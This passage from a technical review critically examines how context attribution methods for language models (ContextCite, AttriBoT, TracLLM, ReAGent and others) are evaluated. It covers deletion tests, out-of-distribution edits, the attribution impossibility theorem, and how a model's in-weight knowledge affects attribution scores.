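| Llama 3 8B | ContextCite | 64.23 | 0.97 | 41.66 | 0.87 | 52.79 | 0.94 |
| | AttriBoT | 38.94 | 0.88 | 23.29 | 0.76 | 52.48 | 0.85 |
| | TracLLM | 17.26 | 0.64 | 22.32 | 0.71 | 42.76 | 0.82 |
| | TokenShapley | 11.24 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 6.80 | 0.26 |
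| Qwen3 8B | ContextCite | 61.66 | 0.96 | 45.20 | 0.87 | 51.86 | 0.94 |
| | AttriBoT | 99.75 | 0.94 | 92.24 | 0.85 | 104.86 | 0.87 |
| | TracLLM | 50.23 | 0.76 | 88.65 | 0.81 | 87.21 | 0.74 |
| | TokenShapley | 49.81 | 0.56 | 3.47 | 0.12 | 12.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 32B | ContextCite | 40.89 | 0.90 | 26.51 | 0.77 | 55.90 | 0.85 |
| | AttriBoT | 41.05 | 0.88 | 27.02 | 0.75 | 64.02 | 0.84 |
| | TracLLM | 19.62 | 0.67 | 25.79 | 0.73 | 49.12 | 0.71 |
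| | TokenShapley | 6.46 | 0.46 | 1.24 | 0.11 | 14.48 | 0.33 |

ContextCite has the highest LDS in all nine combinations of model and dataset. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, has the highest top-1 drop in six of them. Trinh and colleagues attribute this difference to the design of the tests, which they say favour methods based on the same assumptions about how to perturb the prompt. In a supplementary run on two more datasets, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, AttriBoT had the highest top-1 drop and ContextCite the highest LDS in every case.

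AttriBoT's advantage often disappears as the number of deleted sources, k, increases, which we should expect. For Qwen3 32B on HotpotQA, it leads 27.02 to 26.51 when one source is deleted but trails 38.16 to 40.06 when five are.

The three exceptions are all on Llama 3 8B. On TyDi QA, for example, ContextCite's top-1 drop is 64.23 and AttriBoT's is 38.94. No method can have a larger top-1 drop than exact leave-one-out if both explain the same responses with the same sources. The paper's appendix gives the exact leave-one-out formula for AttriBoT's score, but ContextCite's larger drop means that either the experiment used some of AttriBoT's shortcuts, such as a smaller proxy model, or the set-up differed between methods.

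The other figures suggest that the discrepancy comes from the set-up. Between Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, ContextCite's drops hardly change on any of the three datasets, while AttriBoT's grow by a factor of about two to four. On HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, deleting ContextCite's top source causes less than half the drop that deleting AttriBoT's does, yet ContextCite's LDS is slightly higher. One possible cause is that the methods were explaining different responses, since the log-probability of a longer response can fall further. Trinh and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. In the supplementary run, AttriBoT's lead was never more than 3.3, which is a plausible gap between a good approximation and the best possible score. The order of the methods in the main table is therefore more reliable than the gaps between their scores, though on Llama 3 8B even the order is doubtful.

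The table also lacks a random ranking, so it doesn't show whether TokenShapley's drop of 0.88 on HotpotQA is better than chance.

Trinh and colleagues suggest testing with right and wrong answers instead of probabilities. Write A for the model's accuracy with the full context, A₀ without any context, A₊ₖ with only the top k sources and A₋ₖ with those sources removed. Their versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness are

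$$\text{Utility} = \frac{A_{+k} - A_0}{A - A_0}, \qquad \text{Removal impact} = \frac{A - A_{-k}}{A - A_0}$$

and the combined score is the square root of their product. Here both should be high. On multiple-choice questions about computer security, TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of nine combinations of model and k, although it never led on the LDS. The measure avoids favouring a particular scoring formula, but it answers a different question. It finds sources that help a model to be *correct*, so a sentence that misled the model into a wrong answer would earn nothing, and that is often the sentence an analyst is looking for.

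### Axioms as an alternative to tests

We can also judge a method by its *axioms*, properties we can prove it has without experiments. The main one here is completeness, which means that the scores sum to the output's change from the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that axioms are the right basis for comparing methods because a proof holds for every dataset and model, whereas different benchmarks rank different methods as most faithful.

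But completeness constrains only the total. Scores of 0, 0, 6 and 0 for the four train sentences add up to the required 6, even though they give all the credit to the sentence about café chairs. The linear weights violate completeness because they sum to 7.5, but they rank the sentences correctly.

Nguyen found a similar separation in the integrated gradients scores on OLMoE-1B-7B. Those scores had left large completeness residuals (gaps between the summed scores and the actual change). Nguyen perturbed 12 positions in the order given by the scores and compared the resulting curves with those from five random orders. The score-based order beat the random orders on 91% of generated tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test.

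The residual only weakly predicted how well a ranking would do. Its rank correlation with the margin over random was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, so larger residuals went with slightly worse rankings on average. Discarding scores with large residuals would have removed many useful rankings. Still, beating a random order is a weak test, and the percentages show only how often rankings passed it, not by how much.

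Nguyen adds that a test should perturb only the features that could receive credit, hold fixed whatever the attribution held fixed, and measure the same output. If only the prompt could receive credit, deleting words from the generated prefix doesn't test the scores, because they don't measure the prefix's influence.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result against relying on axioms. It applies to methods that are both complete and *linear*, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

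The theorem asks whether someone who sees only the scores can tell how the model behaves when a feature changes a little. Suppose a lender's model takes income as an input, and an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of a loan. One feature is enough to show the problem. Let the applicant's value be 1 and the baseline 0, and consider two possible models:

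- Model A has an output equal to the input, so it rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's value, and keeps rising.
- Model B has an output that climbs from 0 at the baseline to 1.1 at an input of 0.9, then falls, passing through 1 at the applicant's value.

Completeness forces the score to be 1 − 0 = 1 in both cases, even though a higher income helps under model A and hurts under model B. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features, because we can add such a function of one feature without changing the other features' scores.

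The general statement concerns any rule that reads the scores and decides between two descriptions of the model's local behaviour. Let a be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first description, that the rule decides correctly, and let b be the same for the second. Then

$$a + b \le 1$$

A coin flip already achieves a + b = 1, so no rule based on the scores can promise more than guessing does.

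The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the small region in question, as a blank input normally does. It also requires a class of possible models flexible enough to behave one way near the real input and another way further off. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. If we know that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and all the usual methods give the right answer.

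This worst-case result shows that any rule fails on some models, which would matter little if trained networks were never among them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of numerical tables and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the scores predicted either the direction of the effect or whether there was any effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

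Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, but the theorem shows that satisfying them doesn't let a reader answer the question about small changes. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Context attribution usually measures the effect of deleting whole sentences, but the proof covers features that vary continuously (Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete features with more than a few values). It therefore doesn't directly cover Shapley values for deleted sentences, although these have a similar weakness: they can be the same whether either of two sources suffices or the model needs both. The theorem doesn't cover ContextCite's weights, because they aren't complete, and Nguyen points out that it doesn't cover the integrated gradients scores on OLMoE either.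 Falling outside the theorem doesn't show that a method works, and the deletion tests are better evidence.

The theorem also allows two simple approaches. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient always distinguishes a feature that affects the output from one that doesn't. For larger changes, one can change the input and run the model, as many times as the question requires. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes about 20,000 runs to find out, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in any of ten pixels moves the output by more than 1%.

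Answering questions about deleting text often takes far fewer runs, because there are no intermediate values to search. Deleting s2 and rescoring once is enough to measure the effect of removing it.

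## Deleted text produces unusual prompts

Deleting text may lower the probability of a response partly by making the prompt unusual, as well as by removing information. Suppose we delete the word "takes" from s2, leaving "The journey 2 h 40 min". The prompt still contains everything needed to work out when Mara arrives. But few sentences in the model's training data were this ungrammatical, so the probability of "16:50" might fall from 0.90 to 0.75. "Takes" would then have a leave-one-out score of 0.18, higher than the 0.12 for the whole departure sentence s1.

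Researchers call such prompts *out-of-distribution*, meaning they differ from the text the model learned from. The model's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to how it used the original prompt.

The problem affects both ablation-based methods and the tests of those methods. ContextCite fits its scores to prompts with about half their sentences missing, and the LDS checks the scores on more prompts of the same kind. If the response becomes less probable whenever a heading is deleted, only because the remaining text is less coherent, the scores will predict that drop and the correct prediction will raise the LDS. A high LDS would then show that the scores predict how the model responds to damaged prompts, which may differ from how it used the intact one.

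This objection is more serious for someone explaining an existing response than for someone planning to remove a document from a search index, because in the second case deletion creates the prompt the model will actually receive. The objection also applies more to deleting words than to deleting sentences, since the train prompt without s2 is still three grammatical sentences.

### Five ways to take out a sentence

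The alternatives to deletion all leave something in place of s2, or hide it from the rest of the prompt.

| What happens to s2 | What it preserves | What it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The wording of the other sentences | A shorter prompt, new positions for later tokens, and phrases that refer to missing text |
| A placeholder for each token | Length and positions | A visible gap, filled with tokens the model may never have seen used this way |
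| An end-of-sequence token for each token | Length and positions | A signal that one text has ended and another begins, so the model may disregard s1 |
| Masked attention | The text itself, its length and its positions | A stretch of prompt that no later token can read, which ordinary text never contains |
| "The journey passes two lakes" | Grammar, and roughly the length and positions | New information, which may distract the model |

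The substitute about lakes removes the journey time without suggesting another. Changing the time to 3 h 40 min would be just as fluent, but the probability of "16:50" would then fall partly because the new time supports a different answer, 17:50.

Researchers still differ in what they substitute for deleted text. *Tracing the Evidence* replaces question tokens with the padding token, which software normally uses to make inputs equal in length, and *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace. Many language models have no padding token, so software often uses the end-of-sequence token instead, and an analyst can insert that token without having chosen it. Many implementations substitute a token to keep the length or the division into tokens stable, as Shilpika and colleagues note, but the resulting prompt can still be very strange.

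### How strange the edited text is

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured this on Gemma-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They used one version fine-tuned to classify texts and another that its developers had trained to follow instructions. For each version, they computed how improbable each of 200 original texts was under the model and set a threshold that only the most improbable 1% exceeded. They then edited between 10% and 50% of the tokens and counted how many edited texts exceeded the threshold.

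The table gives the results for SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The ranges cover the six attribution methods used to choose which tokens to edit.

| Edit | Above threshold, fine-tuned model | Above threshold, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–84% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–3.4% | 97–100% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99.5% |
| Masked attention | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
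| New text from an editing model | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–11% |

For the instruction-tuned model, both placeholders were worse than deletion, although they preserved the length.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret the low figures for the fine-tuned model as evidence that it is resilient to damaged input. The figures could also mean that fine-tuning made the detector less reliable. They cite earlier work showing that fine-tuned models get worse at recognising unusual text, and a review with half its words missing is damaged regardless of which model reads it.

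The wide range for deletion complicates comparisons between methods. On the instruction-tuned model, 20% of texts crossed the threshold when tokens were selected by gradient length, and 84% when they were selected by the gradient multiplied by the embedding. A deletion test of these two methods would partly compare how badly deleting each method's selected tokens damages a sentence. Random deletions of the same size, the usual control, can't fully correct for this because they may do a different amount of damage from either method's deletions.

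### Rewriting the important words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's own test rewrites text instead of deleting it. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B as editors. Each training example was a text with 5–50% of its tokens masked, followed by its label (such as "positive") and the complete original. The editors thus learned to fill gaps to suit a given label.

The test masks the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, then gives the editor the masked text and Gemma's second most likely label. The editor fills the gaps, and Gemma classifies the result. If Gemma's label doesn't change, the test masks another 10%, up to 50% in total. A method does well if the editor can change the label by rewriting few tokens.

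This table shows the average percentage masked with Pythia-1.4B as the editor, where lower is better. IMDB contains full-length film reviews.

| Attribution method | SST-2, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 33.4 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 42.3 |
| Gradient × embedding | 40.5 | 42.9 | 36.1 | 41.2 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 |
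| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 45.4 |

Gradient length performed best on the fine-tuned model. On the instruction-tuned model, erasure did better than gradient length on SST-2, gradient × embedding did better than it on IMDB, and all three methods beat the random baseline by less. On a third dataset of news topics, no method consistently beat the baseline for that model. Integrated gradients may have done poorly because the researchers used only five steps.

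The averages also don't show how often the test fails, because a text whose label never changes counts as 50%. With the instruction-tuned model on SST-2, rewriting the tokens chosen by gradient length changed only 34% of labels, so the other 66% of texts were counted as 50% in the 41.5 average.

The stronger result comes from ranking the attribution methods for each text under all three editors and the four cruder edits in the earlier table. On the fine-tuned model, all seven produced similar rankings. On the instruction-tuned model, only the three editors' rankings agreed closely. We would expect this if damaged text were distorting the cruder tests.

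But the editors could also agree because they share a bias. The researchers fine-tuned all three for the same task, and Pythia and GPT-J were both trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The editor is also given the label it has to produce. In the train example, an editor trying to make the model answer 17:50 could rewrite the café sentence about blue chairs as "All trains are running an hour late". That sentence would then look decisive, although it had nothing to do with the original answer. The test finds places where new words can change the model's answer, but the original answer may not have depended on the words there. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model whose answer it is trying to change.

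The choice of editor affects some of the results. For the instruction-tuned model on IMDB, Pythia-1.4B changed more labels by rewriting tokens chosen by gradient length than by rewriting random ones (37% against 30%). With GPT-J as the editor, rewriting random tokens changed more labels (55.5% against 43.5%).

### The same objection on newer models

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh studied one small model and only classification tasks, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, addressed the same objection with seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and, without using an editing model, either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. For each text, they compared the result with 50 random choices of the same number of tokens.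 The *win rate* is the share of random choices that the method beat.

The choice between deleting and replacing text sometimes changed which attribution method did better. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86% under deletion but 43% under replacement, while gradients had about 84% and 83%. With Qwen 2.5 on the same task, attention's win rate was 77% under both edits.

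The median difference on short texts was much smaller, at 1.7 percentage points. In 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching between deletion and replacement moved attention's win rate across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but replacement gave higher rates on long reviews for most models.

Basu and Chakraborty describe their replacements as closer to natural input than deletion. The replacements preserve length, but the paper's example, "gorgeous a seductive an", is not fluent. If the two tests give different results, at least one is unreliable, but we can't tell which from the difference alone. Basu and Chakraborty's advice to report results under two kinds of edit is still sensible, because a conclusion that holds under both is less likely to come from the damage that either one does.

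### ReAGent

Fluent substitution can also be part of the attribution method. ReAGent, from Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, gets its substitutes from RoBERTa, an older model that learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. ReAGent starts with random scores. It then picks a random 30% of the tokens, the set R, replaces them with RoBERTa's predictions and measures the fall Δp in the probability of the token to be explained. Each token i has a running total L_i, which changes by

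$$L_i \leftarrow L_i + \begin{cases} \operatorname{logit}\!\big(\tfrac{1+\Delta p}{2}\big) & i \in R \\[2pt] \operatorname{logit}\!\big(\tfrac{1-\Delta p}{2}\big) & i \notin R \end{cases} \qquad s = \operatorname{softmax}(L)$$

where logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)), and softmax turns the totals into positive scores that add up to 1. If a replacement lowers the probability of "16:50" from 0.90 to 0.30, Δp is 0.60. Every replaced token gains 1.39 and every other token loses 1.39. A token that happened to be in the wrong set will lose its undeserved credit over many rounds. The process stops when the model still has the target among its three most likely tokens after ReAGent replaces the lowest-scored 70% of the prompt.

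The substitutes can restore the information they were meant to remove. If ReAGent replaces "14:10" in s1, RoBERTa may predict "14:10" again because the same time appears in s4. The probability of "16:50" then doesn't change, and s1 looks unimportant.

Zhao and Shan tested six GPT and OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. ReAGent's average scores beat those of seven other methods in 17 of 18 comparisons. However, an appendix reports that random substitute words gave higher comprehensiveness than RoBERTa's substitutes on all six models. RoBERTa's main advantage was speed. It needed about 100 to 360 rounds on average, while random words needed more than 3,000. The extra rounds may have improved the random words' scores. Random words may also have done well because the test, described next, damages the input too.

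### Dropping parts of a token

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed the tests that Zhao and Shan adapted. Instead of removing whole tokens, these *soft* tests set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. If x_i is the embedding and a_i the token's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_{ik} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

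Each e_ik is 1 with probability q_i and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers in the sufficiency test, where q_i = a_i, and about 20% in the comprehensiveness test, where q_i = 1 − a_i.

Write p for the probability of the original prediction with the full text, p₊ for its probability in the sufficiency test, p₋ in the comprehensiveness test and p₀ when every embedding is zero. As long as p is greater than p₀, the published formulas reduce to

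$$\text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\, p - p_+)}{p - p_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\max(0,\, p - p_-)}{p - p_0}$$

Higher is better for both, unlike the sufficiency measure in the previous section. For generated text, Zhao and Shan replace each difference in probability with the Hellinger distance, which compares the whole next-token distributions P and P′:

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\big)^2}$$

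Zhao and Aletras measured how often each test ranked real attributions above random scores for BERT-type classifiers. The share rose from 39% with ordinary deletion to 53% with the soft version for comprehensiveness, and from 35% to 46% for sufficiency. Chance would give 50%, so the soft sufficiency test still ranked random scores higher more often than not. The comparison assumes that real attributions are better than random ones, which may not hold for every method. An embedding with a fifth of its numbers left doesn't correspond to any word, so the soft tests don't produce natural input either.

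They are also biased. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on this test, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a common power, chosen so that their average equals a fixed value π and every method keeps the same expected number of words. Their version also drops whole embeddings instead of parts of them.

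ReAGent did much worse under the corrected tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Averaged over five datasets, its sufficiency was the lowest of any non-random method on both models, and its comprehensiveness was about the same as the random baseline's. Huang and Chan were introducing a competing method, and the datasets only partly overlap with the original ones. Still, the results on newer models don't support the claim that ReAGent is consistently more faithful.

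### Models whose rules we know

All these tests lack an independent record of what the model used. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) avoided this problem in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* by training tiny networks on *formal languages*, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In the simplest language, a string is valid if its first two symbols match. A network that classifies every string correctly has to compare those two symbols, so a good method should give that pair the highest interaction score.

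A second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])". The table shows how highly two methods ranked the matching brackets, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.5. One method removes a pair of symbols and measures the effect, and the other averages the interaction score over subsets, as Shapley values do for single sources. The last two columns give results for the same methods on RoBERTa, fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. For RoBERTa, the pairs counted as correct are words linked in a grammatical analysis of the sentence.

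| Replacement | Brackets, pair removed | Brackets, Shapley interaction | RoBERTa, pair removed | RoBERTa, Shapley interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Symbols or words drawn by frequency | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Symbols that fit the remaining ones | 0.96 | 0.99 | – | – |
| The other type of bracket | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |

On brackets, the results improve as the replacement gets closer to a valid string. When every round bracket is swapped for a square one and vice versa, the string stays valid but differs from the original at every position, and both methods find every pair. This supports using fluent substitutes. On RoBERTa, however, the order reverses, and zeros do better than words drawn by frequency.

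Jumelet and Zuidema call the difficulty of extending such results to larger models the "Attribution Generalisation problem" and do not solve it. They suggest that zeros may be a more neutral input for RoBERTa. The reference may also be at fault, because RoBERTa can judge a sentence without using the grammatical links a linguist would identify. RoBERTa is small and old by current standards, and the experiment concerns pairs, so it gives little guidance on scoring single passages for a modern language model.

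Text that researchers plant in a prompt is a more practical source of known answers in large models. Deleting an inserted instruction, as in the TracLLM tests, or a distractor added to an arithmetic problem restores the original, natural prompt, so gaps in the text can't explain the change in the response. But deleting any other part of the prompt can still damage it.

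## When the model already knows the answer

Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and the model, as in the earlier example, has already learned this from training. Deleting the sentence barely lowers the probability of the answer "Berlin", so its leave-one-out score is close to zero even though the sentence fully supports the answer. Researchers call information that a model can produce without the prompt *in-weight knowledge*, after the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

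A score near zero can also mean that a source is irrelevant or that another source repeats it. The table gives invented probabilities for a one-word answer.

| Source being scored | Full context | Without this source | No context | This source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant; model doesn't know the answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Repeated elsewhere; model doesn't know the answer | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
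| Supports the answer; model knows it | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant; model knows the answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The leave-one-out score is about 0.01 or less in all four rows. A no-context run, which keeps the question but removes every source, separates the top two rows from the bottom two. If the answer becomes improbable, it depended on something in the context, and testing each source alone can reveal whether one repeats another. If the answer stays probable, deletion hardly distinguishes a supporting sentence from an irrelevant one, so someone has to read the source or use a tool that compares it with the answer.

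If we replace the correct answer in the document with a false one, such as "Bonn", and the model answers "Bonn", we know it can follow the document against its own memory. We still don't know whether it relied on the original sentence, which agreed with its memory.

The no-context run often gives an intermediate result. If the answer has a probability of 0.40 from memory and 0.95 with the source, the source scores 0.86, which measures only how much it raised the probability above 0.40. Long responses are also harder to interpret. A model may have learned every fact in a summary during training but still give the exact wording a low probability without the document, so it is better to score only the words that state the fact.

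Trinh and colleagues describe how low scores could mislead a software assistant that answers a question about pandas, a Python library. The documentation in the prompt gives the correct version for a function, but it scores low because the model already knows the answer. A system that discards low-scored passages would remove the one a programmer needs to check the answer.

### Teaching a model the answers

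Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to know which facts a model learned from it. Trinh and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on one collection of cybersecurity texts and kept a second collection out of training. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B, so the fine-tuned models had learned many of the answers.

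The questions came from the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark about potentially dangerous knowledge. For each question, a search tool retrieved ten passages of about 500 tokens from the training texts and ten from the unseen texts. GPT-4o rated their relevance, and the researchers kept the three highest-rated passages from each collection. They shuffled the six passages, and GPT-4o added linking phrases so that they read as one document. The resulting dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 questions.

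The evaluation uses four metrics:

- The *base-model context attribution score* (BCS) is the combined score described earlier, based on how far accuracy survives with only the top k passages and how far it falls without them. It uses the model before fine-tuning.
- *Cross-model context attribution consistency* (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the six passages before and after fine-tuning.
- The *attribution preservation score* (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC, so a method needs both to do well.
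- *Source separation precision* (SSP) is the share of passages for which a method correctly labels the origin as training texts or unseen texts.

CAC uses a measure called rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d \ge 1} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d$$

where A_d is the share of passages that the two top-d lists have in common. With ρ = 0.5, half the weight depends on whether both rankings have the same passage in first place.

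| Model | Method | CAC | BCS, k = 1 | BCS, k = 3 | APS, k = 1 | APS, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| | TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| | AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| | TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | ContextCite | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| | TokenShapley | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
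| | AttriBoT | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| | TracLLM | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 32B | ContextCite | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| | TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| | AttriBoT | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| | TracLLM | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

The CAC values range from 0.34 to 0.56, while two random orders of six passages would score about 0.31 to 0.33, depending on how the calculation handles the end of the list. On Qwen3 8B, the AttriBoT and TracLLM rankings after fine-tuning therefore matched those from before it barely better than chance.

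Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on what the model knows as well as on the context. This is plausible, but noise could explain some of the change in rankings. Because ContextCite chooses its ablations at random, its ranking can change between runs on the same model. Once a model can answer from memory, all six scores may also be so small that chance differences determine their order. Repeating the attribution on one model, or fine-tuning on unrelated text, would show how much of the change comes from the new knowledge.

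The sizes of the scores are easier to interpret. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted lower, as expected when the model needs the passages less. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly because the method compares internal representations of the text instead of measuring the probability of the answer.

The BCS values for Llama need particular caution. Both parts of the score are fractions of the accuracy gained from the full context. For ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, all 18 of these fractions are multiples of an eighth, such as 0.25, 0.38 and 0.75. This suggests that the context helped Llama answer only about eight more questions correctly, so one question would change a fraction by 0.125. The paper gives no sample size for this comparison. If it used all 1,987 questions, eight more correct answers would raise accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

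Removing TracLLM's top passage eliminated 75% of Llama's gain, but removing its top two eliminated only 38%, which looks like noise. The Qwen3 8B fractions fit multiples of 1/43, which suggests a larger but still modest number of questions. TracLLM's lead in BCS on the two Qwen models is therefore more convincing than any ordering on Llama.

### Why the origin labels came out at chance

The SSP test uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the original model did not. None of the methods labels a passage's origin, so Trinh and colleagues added a rule to each. Under the rule for AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counted as unseen if it received at least a sixth of the total positive score, and as learned otherwise.

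The rule for ContextCite and TracLLM also takes account of the no-context run. If s is a passage's score as a fraction of the highest score, and p measures how well the model recovers the response without context, the passage counts as unseen when s is positive and

$$s \ge p\,(1-s)$$

A model that fully recovers the response has p = 1, so an unseen passage needs at least half the highest score.

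The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama, where guessing would give 0.50. On Llama and Qwen3 8B, the scores separated the two groups no better than chance at any threshold, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the poor results.

But the test makes this outcome likely. The model can answer all the selected questions without any of the six passages, so removing an unseen passage should matter as little as removing a learned one. The labels record which collection a passage came from, but a model can know an answer without having seen a particular passage about it. The rules also label an irrelevant passage as learned, because its score is low. The result shows that these scores can't be used to determine what was in the training data, which they weren't designed to do.

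### Should a score change when the model learns the fact?

Trinh and colleagues hold that a faithful method should give a contributing passage the same score whether or not the model has already learned its content. They distinguish the effect of a passage's text from the role of the knowledge it contains. In the Berlin example, deleting the text has no effect on the answer, but the answer still depends on the knowledge that Berlin is the capital, which they think a score near zero hides.

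If contribution means a causal effect on a particular model, the passage's score should change after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model needed the passage to answer correctly. Afterwards it gives the same answer without the passage, so a method that still assigned the passage a high score would be wrong about the effect of deleting it.

The causal definition fits the purpose of context attribution better. Only corroboration should be independent of the model. A tool that matched passages to the answer by their wording, without running the model, would rank them identically before and after fine-tuning and get a perfect CAC. Trinh and colleagues include BCS in APS because they recognise that a consistent ranking can still be wrong. But BCS uses only the original model, so a method could rank the passages on that model, reuse the ranking for the fine-tuned one and do very well on APS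 without examining the fine-tuned model.

Still, they are right that deletion scores have a weakness here. When a passage and the model's memory can each produce the answer, the two are like duplicate sources. Shapley values could split the credit between them, as they do between duplicates, if we had the model both with and without the knowledge.

In the invented probabilities from the first table, the passage raises the probability of the answer from 0.02 to 0.95 in the original model and from 0.93 to 0.95 in the fine-tuned one. It adds 0.93 in one case and 0.02 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.475. Fine-tuning adds 0.91 without the passage and nothing with it, so its Shapley value is 0.455. The two values sum to 0.93, the total rise from 0.02 to 0.95. The WMDP-Cyber++ experiment has the pair of models this calculation needs, but an analyst studying an ordinary model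 has no copy of it from before it learned the fact.

In practice, it is better to report two results than to use one score for both meanings. A deletion score shows whether the answer depended on the passage, and a separate check shows whether the passage supports the answer. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, trained small models for the second check. A larger model wrote questions and answers from chosen Wikipedia sentences, so the researchers knew which sentences supported each answer. They then added articles on similar topics as distractors. The trained models usually beat much larger models that were only given instructions. This method doesn't involve examining the model that wrote the answer, so knowledge stored in that model's weights doesn't affect the results.

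### Looking for traces of training data

A model's internal vectors might reveal in-weight knowledge even when the answer doesn't. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, run a model with and without a passage and compare the vectors it computes. If h_ℓ^c is the vector at the last token in layer ℓ with the passage and h_ℓ^0 is the vector without it, they calculate

$$\text{LTS}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^c - h_\ell^0,\; v_\ell \rangle$$

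which measures how far the passage moves the vector along a direction v_ℓ. By default, v_ℓ is the direction in which these differences vary most across examples. A small classifier combines the results from 10 to 23 layers and predicts whether the passage was in the training data.

The tests used nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers used 250 short Wikipedia passages to measure the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one. The classifier scored between 0.71 and 0.95, while methods that use only the probability of the passage's text scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

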